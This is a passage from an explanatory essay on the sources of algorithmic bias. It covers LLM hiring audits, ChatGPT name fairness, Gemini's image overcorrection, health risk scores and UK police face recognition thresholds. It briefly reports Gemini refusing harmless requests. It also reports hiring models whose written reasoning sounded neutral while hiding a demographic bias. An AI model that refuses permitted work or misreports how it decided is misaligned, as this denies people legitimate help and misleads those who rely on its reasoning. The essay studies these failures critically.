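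Sivakumar and colleagues partly closed this gap. They tested versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning and again found correlations of at least 0.96 between plain continuation and prompting. When they compared these versions with their instruction-tuned counterparts, the correlations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Mean bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. In these two models, the pattern existed before instruction tuning and remained afterward. Commercial developers usually add further training stages, which the comparison does not cover.

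The figure for age is weaker than it looks because it rests on only two classes, old and not old, with five model runs each. The ten points form two clusters, and a straight line fits two tight clusters almost perfectly as long as they keep their order. The gender figure is much sounder because it covers 40 occupations.

Even a sound correlation shows only the order of the biases, not their size. Suppose a model's selection bias for three occupations is 60, 20 and −40 points, and a prompt reduces these to 6, 2 and −4. The correlation is 1, even though the prompt has removed 90% of the bias. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's mean bias fell from 22.0% in plain continuation to 9.9% under prompting, while the correlation between the two was 0.94. The table gives mean bias in per cent, with the correlation with plain continuation in brackets.

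| Model | Plain continuation | Ordinary prompt | Placeholder method | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |

(Mistral is missing because its published figures for the ordinary prompt match Llama 3 8B's in every column, probably through a copying error.)

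The last two columns show attempts to remove the bias by prompting. The placeholder method asks the question first with neutral terms, then with the original ones. It cut Falcon's bias by a third, although the correlation alone would suggest that almost all the bias had transferred. It also lowered Falcon's accuracy by about 16 points. In the other method, the prompt asserts the opposite of a stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This nearly tripled Llama 3 70B's mean bias, from 9.9% to 29.0%, because the model was now biased in the opposite direction, even though its strongly negative correlation would look like success if the aim were to stop bias transfer.

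It is also hard to tell how much of the correlation comes from any particular model. The stereotypes in all four closely follow the real gender majorities in American occupations, so one model's bias before prompting would probably correlate well with a different model's bias afterwards. Steed and colleagues could measure the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning a copy of RoBERTa that had none. The same test isn't possible with prompting, because a model without pretraining can't follow a prompt. A deployer's realistic alternative is another pretrained model, and under the same ordinary prompt, Falcon's mean bias was almost three times Llama 3 70B's.

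### What post-training adds

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction tuning. They repeated each pairing with three random seeds, which gave 12 models, and scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical reasoning. For instance, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

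Models that shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but 0.104 still indicates a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they learned from. The same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more similar in design.

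The scores before instruction tuning complicate the claim that bias begins in pretraining. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. On one version of a test for it, where 0 means no bias, T5 went from −0.03 before its original instruction tuning to 0.50 afterwards, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most of the OLMo models kept a negative score and most of the T5 models a positive one. The pretrained model therefore influenced the direction of a bias that barely showed before instruction tuning. A laboratory that tested only its pretrained model would have missed this bias.

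Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its published training stages. They wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and put each to the model 30 times. If one answer came back more than 65% of the time, they counted it as a bias. The share of requests with such a favourite rose at every stage:

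- 17.8% after pretraining;
- 35.8% after training on sample answers;
- 46.2% after training on preferences between answers;
- 51.5% after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

The researchers then asked each question in 30 everyday settings, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Favourites that persisted across these settings rose only slightly, from 9.8% of requests after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training. Almost all the growth in favourites came from those that depended on the wording. The team concludes that pretraining largely sets the persistent favourites. This fairly describes the totals, but individual favourites changed more. Even among the most persistent favourites after the second stage, only 62.3% matched the pretrained model's top answer.

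Vo and colleagues also report that persistent favourites are harder to remove, but their figures support this only for prompting, not for further training. Rewritten instructions removed about 15% of the persistent favourites and 23% of the others. Training on varied answers cut the persistent ones from 10.8% to 6.3% of requests and the others from 25.0% to 14.7%. Relative to their starting levels, these are falls of about 42% and 41%.

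Neither study measures social injustice. Stereotyping is only one of the 32 biases that Itzhak and colleagues tested, and the other study's example, a fixed preference about butterflies, is not unfair to anyone. Both studies help explain how a model acquires its tendencies, but evidence about unfair treatment has to come from tests closer to real use.

### Names in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can store a user's first name and draw on it in later conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested whether the name affects the answers. The researchers took about 1.1 million real prompts and generated new replies as if the users had had different names. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each pair of replies fitted a harmful stereotype, without knowing which reply had gone to which name.

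A single pair proves little, since the replies vary from one attempt to the next anyway. Someone who asks for projects for "ECE", for example, may get ideas for teaching young children or for electrical engineering. If women and men each get one kind of reply half the time, a quarter of the pairs will give teaching to the woman and engineering to the man purely by chance. Another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated

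net rate = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share that fit its reverse),

which is zero when the name has no effect.

For gender, the net rate over random conversations was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality. With the same model, rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had filled in.

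Eloundou and colleagues also tested earlier versions of four models, which had learned from sample answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. On a selection of tasks known to show bias, the finished models' stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower. This is the most direct evidence that post-training can reduce a social bias in a widely used product. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have made other corrections at the same stage. It also starts partway through post-training, so it doesn't show how biased the pretrained models were.

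The finding seems to conflict with the Olmo results, where every stage of post-training added bias. This is probably because developers correct the biases they look for. OpenAI had good reason to discourage gender stereotypes, but no one had much reason to vary which butterfly a model chooses. If so, biases that no developer has thought to test for are the most likely to reach the public.

The method also has limits. GPT-4o's verdicts correlated strongly with people's on gender (0.86) but much less on differences between Hispanic and white users (0.34). Because the test changes the user's name but not their writing, it can't detect worse answers to people who write in a dialect or in imperfect English. The researchers could not tell what users did with the replies.

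### Language models as recruiters

Several groups have tested language models on deciding whether to interview a job applicant, rather than on giving advice to a named user. They adapted a standard test for discrimination by employers, in which researchers submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to just the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and to just the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is

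(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%,

slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment had found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gender followed a similar course. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80.

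Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected a bias learned from human text and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test any model before its post-training, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. If they are right, anyone relying on a measurement of the pretrained model would have been mistaken about who would be harmed. A white man whom one of these systems turned down because of his name would have been wronged by the attempt to correct a bias that originally favoured white men.

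The deployer's own text can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against discrimination kept bias low in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the instructions still in place, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black and female candidates. The justifications in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral and gave no hint of the bias.

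Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that changes the model's internal calculations. They located the directions in those calculations that separate Black from white candidates and women from men, and moved the model's representation of every candidate to the midpoint. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, usually with little loss of the model's ability. Most customers of closed models can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internals.

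Other wording can turn the bias against women and minorities. In tests of six open models, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job adverts written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates, while more communal language partly restored them. Adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. These effects depended mainly on labels stating each candidate's group. Real applications seldom include such labels, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

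The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. They prompted each model to act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert, and the male versions got the higher average in all ten combinations, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and a different DeepSeek model had favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao and colleagues' interview test. An employer using similar models for both tasks could therefore interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

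Gender does not account for all of the salary gap, because the male and female versions also described candidates differently, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models prompted to act as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

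Averages for a whole race or gender can also hide which candidates are disadvantaged. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 invented résumés, and Keita and colleagues report that the model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates when it scored résumés directly, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models gave candidates lower scores for having any name, while others gave them higher scores.

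Researchers wrote the prompts for these audits, so the results can't show how often any employer's system treats applicants this way, or whether recruiters follow its advice. They do show that a deployer can't work out the direction of a bias from the training data, because the same family of models may disadvantage different people depending on its version, the job advert and the decision it has to make.

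### Gemini's pictures of people

Gao and colleagues could only infer that a developer had overcorrected, but Google acknowledged in February 2024 that it had done so. Its Gemini chatbot had recently begun generating pictures of people, and users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended the feature within about three weeks of its launch.

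Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Image generators tend to reproduce the narrow mix of people in their training pictures, and Google did not want a request for football players to produce people of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

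In this case, skewed training pictures gave Google a reason to tune the model, but the tuning produced the fault that users saw. The data are part of the explanation, because less skewed pictures might have made the tuning unnecessary. Google still chose how to tune the model and released it without catching the failure. It could also stop the harm quickly, because the model ran on its own servers.

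## Product decisions that create, enlarge or remove disparities

Google's tuning of Gemini was one product decision. Any team that turns a model into a product must also decide what the system will predict, how high a score has to be before someone acts on it, what kind of network to use, how far to shrink it, and whether to test it on different groups. These decisions can create a disparity even when the data and model are sound, and can also remove one that came from the data or the model.

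### What the system predicts

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The software gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. The developer left race out of the inputs and trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

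The software predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so it was fair by that measure. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, largely because they received less care. To see what follows, suppose that each group's expected cost is proportional to its need:

cost = k × need,

where k is the amount spent per unit of need and is lower for Black patients. Two patients get the same score when their expected costs are equal, and then

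(Black patient's need) / (white patient's need) = (k for white patients) / (k for Black patients),

which is greater than 1. If the system spends $1,000 per unit of need on white patients and $800 on Black patients, a cut-off of $8,000 admits white patients with a need of 8 but Black patients only with a need of 10. More data or a better network would not help, because a more accurate prediction of cost would reproduce the difference in spending more faithfully.

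The hospital's records fitted this explanation. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

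The researchers then trained new models to predict different quantities. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The developer confirmed in its own records of 3.7 million patients that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score from the original model. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this gap by 84%.

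The bias came from the data in the sense that the records described a health system that spends less on Black patients, an injustice that existed before the software. But the spending records were accurate, and the same files also listed the patients' illnesses, so the developer could remove most of the gap by changing what the software predicted. The new label still underestimates some patients' needs, though less than the old one did. Doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

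### How a threshold affects a fair model

Face search software compares a photograph with each photograph in a database and reports those that score above a chosen threshold. The results can be unequal even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

Suppose that the model wrongly matches two people from the same group once in 10 million comparisons, whichever group it is, and never confuses people from different groups. A police database holds 1 million photographs of group A and 100,000 of group B. If the person police are looking for is not in the database, the chance that the search returns at least one wrong person is

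1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance of error in each comparison and N is the number of photographs from that person's group. This gives 9.5% for group A and 1.0% for group B. The model treats every pair alike, and the disparity comes from whose photographs the police hold.

Raising the threshold enough to make wrong matches a hundred times rarer lowers the rates to about 0.1% and 0.01%. One group's rate is still ten times the other's, but the gap shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to less than 0.1.

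### The British police test

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the detailed test results.

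The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. Because the groups were the same size, the effect in the invented example could not explain a gap between them. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the software should have found it. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was wrong. The second set gives the

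false positive identification rate = (searches that return someone above the threshold) / (all searches),

counting only searches for people who are not in the database. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found, all volunteers | False positives, all volunteers | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women | False positives, Black men |
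|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers was more than 130 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is unreliable because the white volunteers' rate, 0.04%, amounts to only about one search. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is much more reliable. At 0.70, the ratio was only 4.4 but the difference was 39 points, so quoting only the ratios would make the lower threshold look fairer.

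The highest threshold, 0.90, produced no false positives but more missed matches, and the rate of missed matches also differed by race. The software found the right person for 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A missed match does little harm to a suspect, but police also use the system to identify missing people.

A false positive harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, usually someone from the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. Police therefore also affect which groups are harmed when they choose whose faces to search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. White men account for 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the people wrongly returned as the top match. Asian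 men account for 7% of arrests but would be 27% of those wrongly returned, and Black women account for 1% of arrests but would be 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

These figures are not estimates of error in real investigations, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often have only a poor still from a security camera. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which creates more chances of a wrong match.

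### A higher threshold, adopted and reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from a review by the laboratory, more than a year before the public did. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

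Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the missing matches were correct, so their account doesn't show whether the police lost much. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of people the software correctly found, out of those it should have found, fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. On clear photographs, the change looks worthwhile. But a blurred picture of the right person may score too low to pass, so in practice the higher threshold probably removed some real leads as well as false ones.

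The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but other figures give some indication of it. The Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that level, and at those thresholds the differences between groups are large. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate as the source for its figure that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. That is much closer to the 56% at the lower threshold than to the 14% at the higher one, which also suggests that police have not restored the higher threshold.

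The people who kept the lower threshold knew what it did. In Stinson's terms, the charge against them would be recklessness rather than negligence, so the council has to argue that the risk was reasonable. It can point to the crimes the extra leads help solve and the officers who check each match. The Home Office describes those checks as long-standing safeguards against the bias, but the laboratory did not test them.

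### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia scores faces on a different scale. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those two scores gave perfect results for every group.

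A badly chosen threshold could still bring differences back. At a threshold of 2,010, the overall false positive rate was 5.0%, with 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by race were not statistically significant at this threshold, but a test with only 401 volunteers could easily have missed a real difference. At 7,727, the software correctly identified 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

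The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) overstates the evidence when it calls the new algorithm "without bias". The laboratory found settings at which the algorithm made no errors on one set of mostly good photographs. Police forces can start using it in 2027. The inspectorate has found that the existing algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

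### Did the threshold cause the disparity?

A defender of the police could say that the threshold only exposed a difference that training had already put into the software. Good evidence supports part of this argument. The test used the same threshold for everyone and a database with groups of equal size, yet wrong matches for Black women tended to get higher scores than wrong matches for white men, and the software produced those scores before anyone chose a threshold.

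The two algorithms also produced different disparities when their overall error rates were similar. With Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, and the rate for Black volunteers was 5.5 percentage points higher than for white volunteers. With Idemia's at a threshold of 2,212, the overall rate was 2.0% and the difference was 0.9 points. The choice of algorithm therefore greatly affects the disparity at thresholds where errors occur.

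The threshold still determined how many people the difference affected. As in the invented example of a biased model and a low threshold, fixing either fault would have removed most of the gap, so neither excuses the other. The police could change the threshold in a few weeks and did so twice, but replacing the algorithm has taken years.

They could also have updated the software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), West African women aged 65 and over had the highest false match rate, which fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024. A deployer that keeps an old version can therefore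 preserve a bias that the vendor has reduced.

It is much harder to say whether the original difference came from training data. The National Physical Laboratory describes its test photographs in detail but says nothing about the photographs Cognitec or Idemia trained on. Cognitec told Biometric Update that it had completely replaced the part of the software that finds faces in a picture, which is a design change, but its comments there do not cover its training data. Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether a published dataset, such as MS-Celeb-1M, contributed to the false matches.

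### Whether balanced training data equalise errors

Researchers who train their own face recognition models can vary the training data and see how error rates change. If unequal group sizes in the data were the only cause of unequal error rates, a model trained on equal numbers from each group should have the same error rate for every group.

*Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2020) reports results for a standard model trained on a set of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each of four racial groups. The model was right about 96% of the time when deciding whether two photographs of white people showed the same person, and about 94% of the time for Black and Asian people. Errors were therefore roughly one and a half times as common for Black and Asian people, even though the training set was balanced.

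Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* that training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a racially balanced set. Sets with extra African faces also gave more equal results. A developer who wants similar error rates across racial groups may therefore need to train on more faces from some groups than from others.

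In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 models, using seven ratios of men to women, two datasets and three training objectives. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, but that mix did not give the highest accuracy for either group. A developer who looked only at the gap could therefore choose a model that is less accurate for both.

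One reason may be that counting people is a crude way to balance a dataset, since two groups of the same size can differ in lighting, pose, hairstyles or the variety of faces they contain. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), Neto and colleagues replaced fixed ethnic labels with continuous ones, so that a face could belong to several categories to different degrees. They trained more than 65 models, and those trained on data balanced this way consistently did better than those trained on equal numbers from each category.

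In two of these experiments, changing the training data did change the disparity, though not in the way that simply counting examples from each group would suggest. A large study of commercial software also suggests that training data matter. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST (2019) examined 189 algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, although some algorithms developed in China did not. The most obvious explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST did not have the training data and could not check.

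Cognitec's training data could well have caused some of the gap in the British test, but we can't establish that from the false positive rates alone. Learning that the data were mostly white faces wouldn't be enough either, since a balanced set might have left some of the gap in place.

### Objective, architecture and compression

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, which can lead to more errors for a smaller group. Suppose a training set has 900 men and 100 women, and a network can learn either of two rules. The first is wrong for 5% of men and 30% of women, which is 45 + 30 = 75 errors. The second is wrong for 8% of men and 10% of women, which is 72 + 10 = 82 errors. Training for the lowest average error selects the first rule, although its error rate for women is three times that of the second.

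With 500 of each, the first rule makes 175 errors and the second makes 90, so training would select the second. A developer could also get the second rule from the original data by minimising the error of whichever group does worst. In this example, changing either the data or the objective removes most of the disparity.

A network's design, or architecture, also affects disparities. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) trained 29 existing face recognition architectures on the same data and compared how well each recognised women and men. Some had larger gaps than others, which the data could not explain. Among the accurate networks, accuracy was only weakly related to fairness, so a developer who picked the most accurate one could easily pick one with a large gap.

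The team then used a program to search for new designs and training settings, judging each candidate on both accuracy and the gap between women and men. On two large sets of celebrity photographs, the search produced networks that were more accurate and fairer than the established designs. They also outperformed established designs to which the researchers had applied standard methods of reducing bias. The new networks kept much of their advantage on other datasets. This is strong evidence that a company can reduce a disparity without collecting new photographs. It doesn't show that design caused the disparity, because a change in design can reduce a disparity that has another cause.

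Developers often compress a trained network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Both methods usually have little effect on average accuracy, which is why developers are comfortable using them.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested networks including one that sorted celebrity portraits by hair colour. Fewer than 1% of its training pictures showed blond men. Compression hardly changed overall accuracy, but the additional errors fell disproportionately on a small set of pictures, often ones with features that were rare in the training data. This is probably because a network needs some of its weights mainly for unusual cases. Those weights contribute little to average accuracy, so a compression method that preserves average accuracy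 can still remove them.

Compression is common. Most models derived directly from IBM's Granite were compressed copies. Even if a laboratory accurately reports a model's error rates, those rates may not hold for the compressed version people use. However, Hooker and colleagues tested fairly small image networks, so the size of the effect in large language models has to be measured separately.

In a later essay, Hooker draws on this work to argue that bias is not only a data problem. Hooker also cites the length of training, since networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, and privacy methods that limit how much a network can learn from any one person. These choices affect rare groups most. Hooker argues that in practice developers often can't repair the data, because they would have to know everyone's race, gender and other characteristics, but that they always have some control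 over the model's design.

The argument shows that a model does not neutrally reflect its data. It is weaker as a defence of biased datasets, because many of its examples depend on a skew already in the data. Compression did disproportionate damage to rare features, and it would have had less skew to amplify if the dataset had contained more pictures of blond men.

### Testing and repair

A developer can correct a disparity only after someone has found it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include many women and a wide range of skin tones. The three companies' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned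 women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

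All three companies released their new versions within seven months of the first audit. Since they could make such large improvements so quickly, lower error rates were already technically possible. Either the companies had not measured the errors or they had not made fixing them a priority.

The audit was not a controlled experiment. Software was improving anyway, and the companies may have tuned theirs to a set of portraits they knew auditors might use again. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos make general progress a less convincing explanation, but nobody had measured their software in the first round. Accuracy at guessing gender also doesn't guarantee accuracy at identifying a suspect, which is a different task.

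The repairs also support the view that data is to blame. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test datasets and improved the classifier. The disparity may have come largely from the company's data, but the company chose that data, could have replaced it, and released the product without making sure it worked for darker-skinned women.

Publicity may explain why these companies acted faster than the British authorities. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, and the companies' customers could read the results. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the police software's bias only days before the public did and was disappointed not to have been told earlier, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Some deployers act on their own tests. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition,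 which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The government now plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race before police use such technology. It also plans to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office announcement does not mention thresholds. Cognitec's software would have passed a test at a threshold of 0.90, with no false positives for any group, but police could then have used it at 0.80.

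## How biased outputs become decisions about people

In response to the bias in British police software, the Home Office says that an officer checks each match. Similarly, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said in one survey that they reject nobody without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires people to supervise AI in high-impact uses, but Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out that current law doesn't define adequate supervision.

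How much a check helps depends on how closely people follow the output. Suppose that hiring software wrongly marks 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men as weak, and that a recruiter rejects 80% of the applicants marked weak and 20% of those marked strong. The recruiter then rejects 38% of the women and 32% of the men, so a gap of 10 points in the software's output becomes a gap of 6 points in the decisions. In general, if the recruiter treats both groups alike,

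gap in decisions = (a − b) × gap in outputs,

where a is the share of applicants the recruiter rejects when the software marks them weak, and b is the share when it marks them strong. A recruiter who ignores the software has a = b and passes on nothing. One who always obeys it passes on everything.

However, recruiters may not treat both groups alike. If this recruiter rejects only 60% of the men marked weak, the gap returns to 10 points. If the recruiter distrusts the software's judgement of women and rejects only half of the women marked weak, 29% of women are rejected, compared with 32% of men.

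### Shortlisting with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how much of an AI system's racial bias people pass on. They analysed 1,526 shortlisting decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each task showed five résumés for a job, two from white men, two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and a fifth from a candidate with the wrong experience. An earlier panel had rated the first four about equally qualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got two of the interview places.

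The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. To set the level they called moderate bias, they had three published language models rank the résumés and copied the rate at which the models favoured white candidates. In other tasks, they reversed that preference or had the AI recommend candidates from only one group. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, were as follows.

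| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% |

In their own choices, participants reproduced practically all of the moderate bias and about four-fifths of the severe bias, so they mostly accepted bias even when it was obvious. That is worse than Kyra Wilson, who led the study, suggested when she told the university, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs after seeing an AI that recommended no white candidates.

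A candidate's chance of an interview can be calculated from the 90% figure. Let p be the chance that a shortlist has two white men on it. Each white candidate is then chosen with probability p + (1 − p)/2, and each non-white candidate with probability p/2 + (1 − p), a difference of p − ½. When p is 90.4%, a white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified non-white candidate has a 55% chance. With moderate bias, the chances are about 88% and 63%, which is still a large gap.

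The design probably overstates how readily recruiters follow recommendations in practice. When four candidates are equally good and there are four minutes to choose, following a recommendation is a sensible way to break the tie, whereas a recruiter who sees that one applicant is clearly better has a reason to overrule the software. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, although this made no detectable difference within the sample. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 decisions because participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations.

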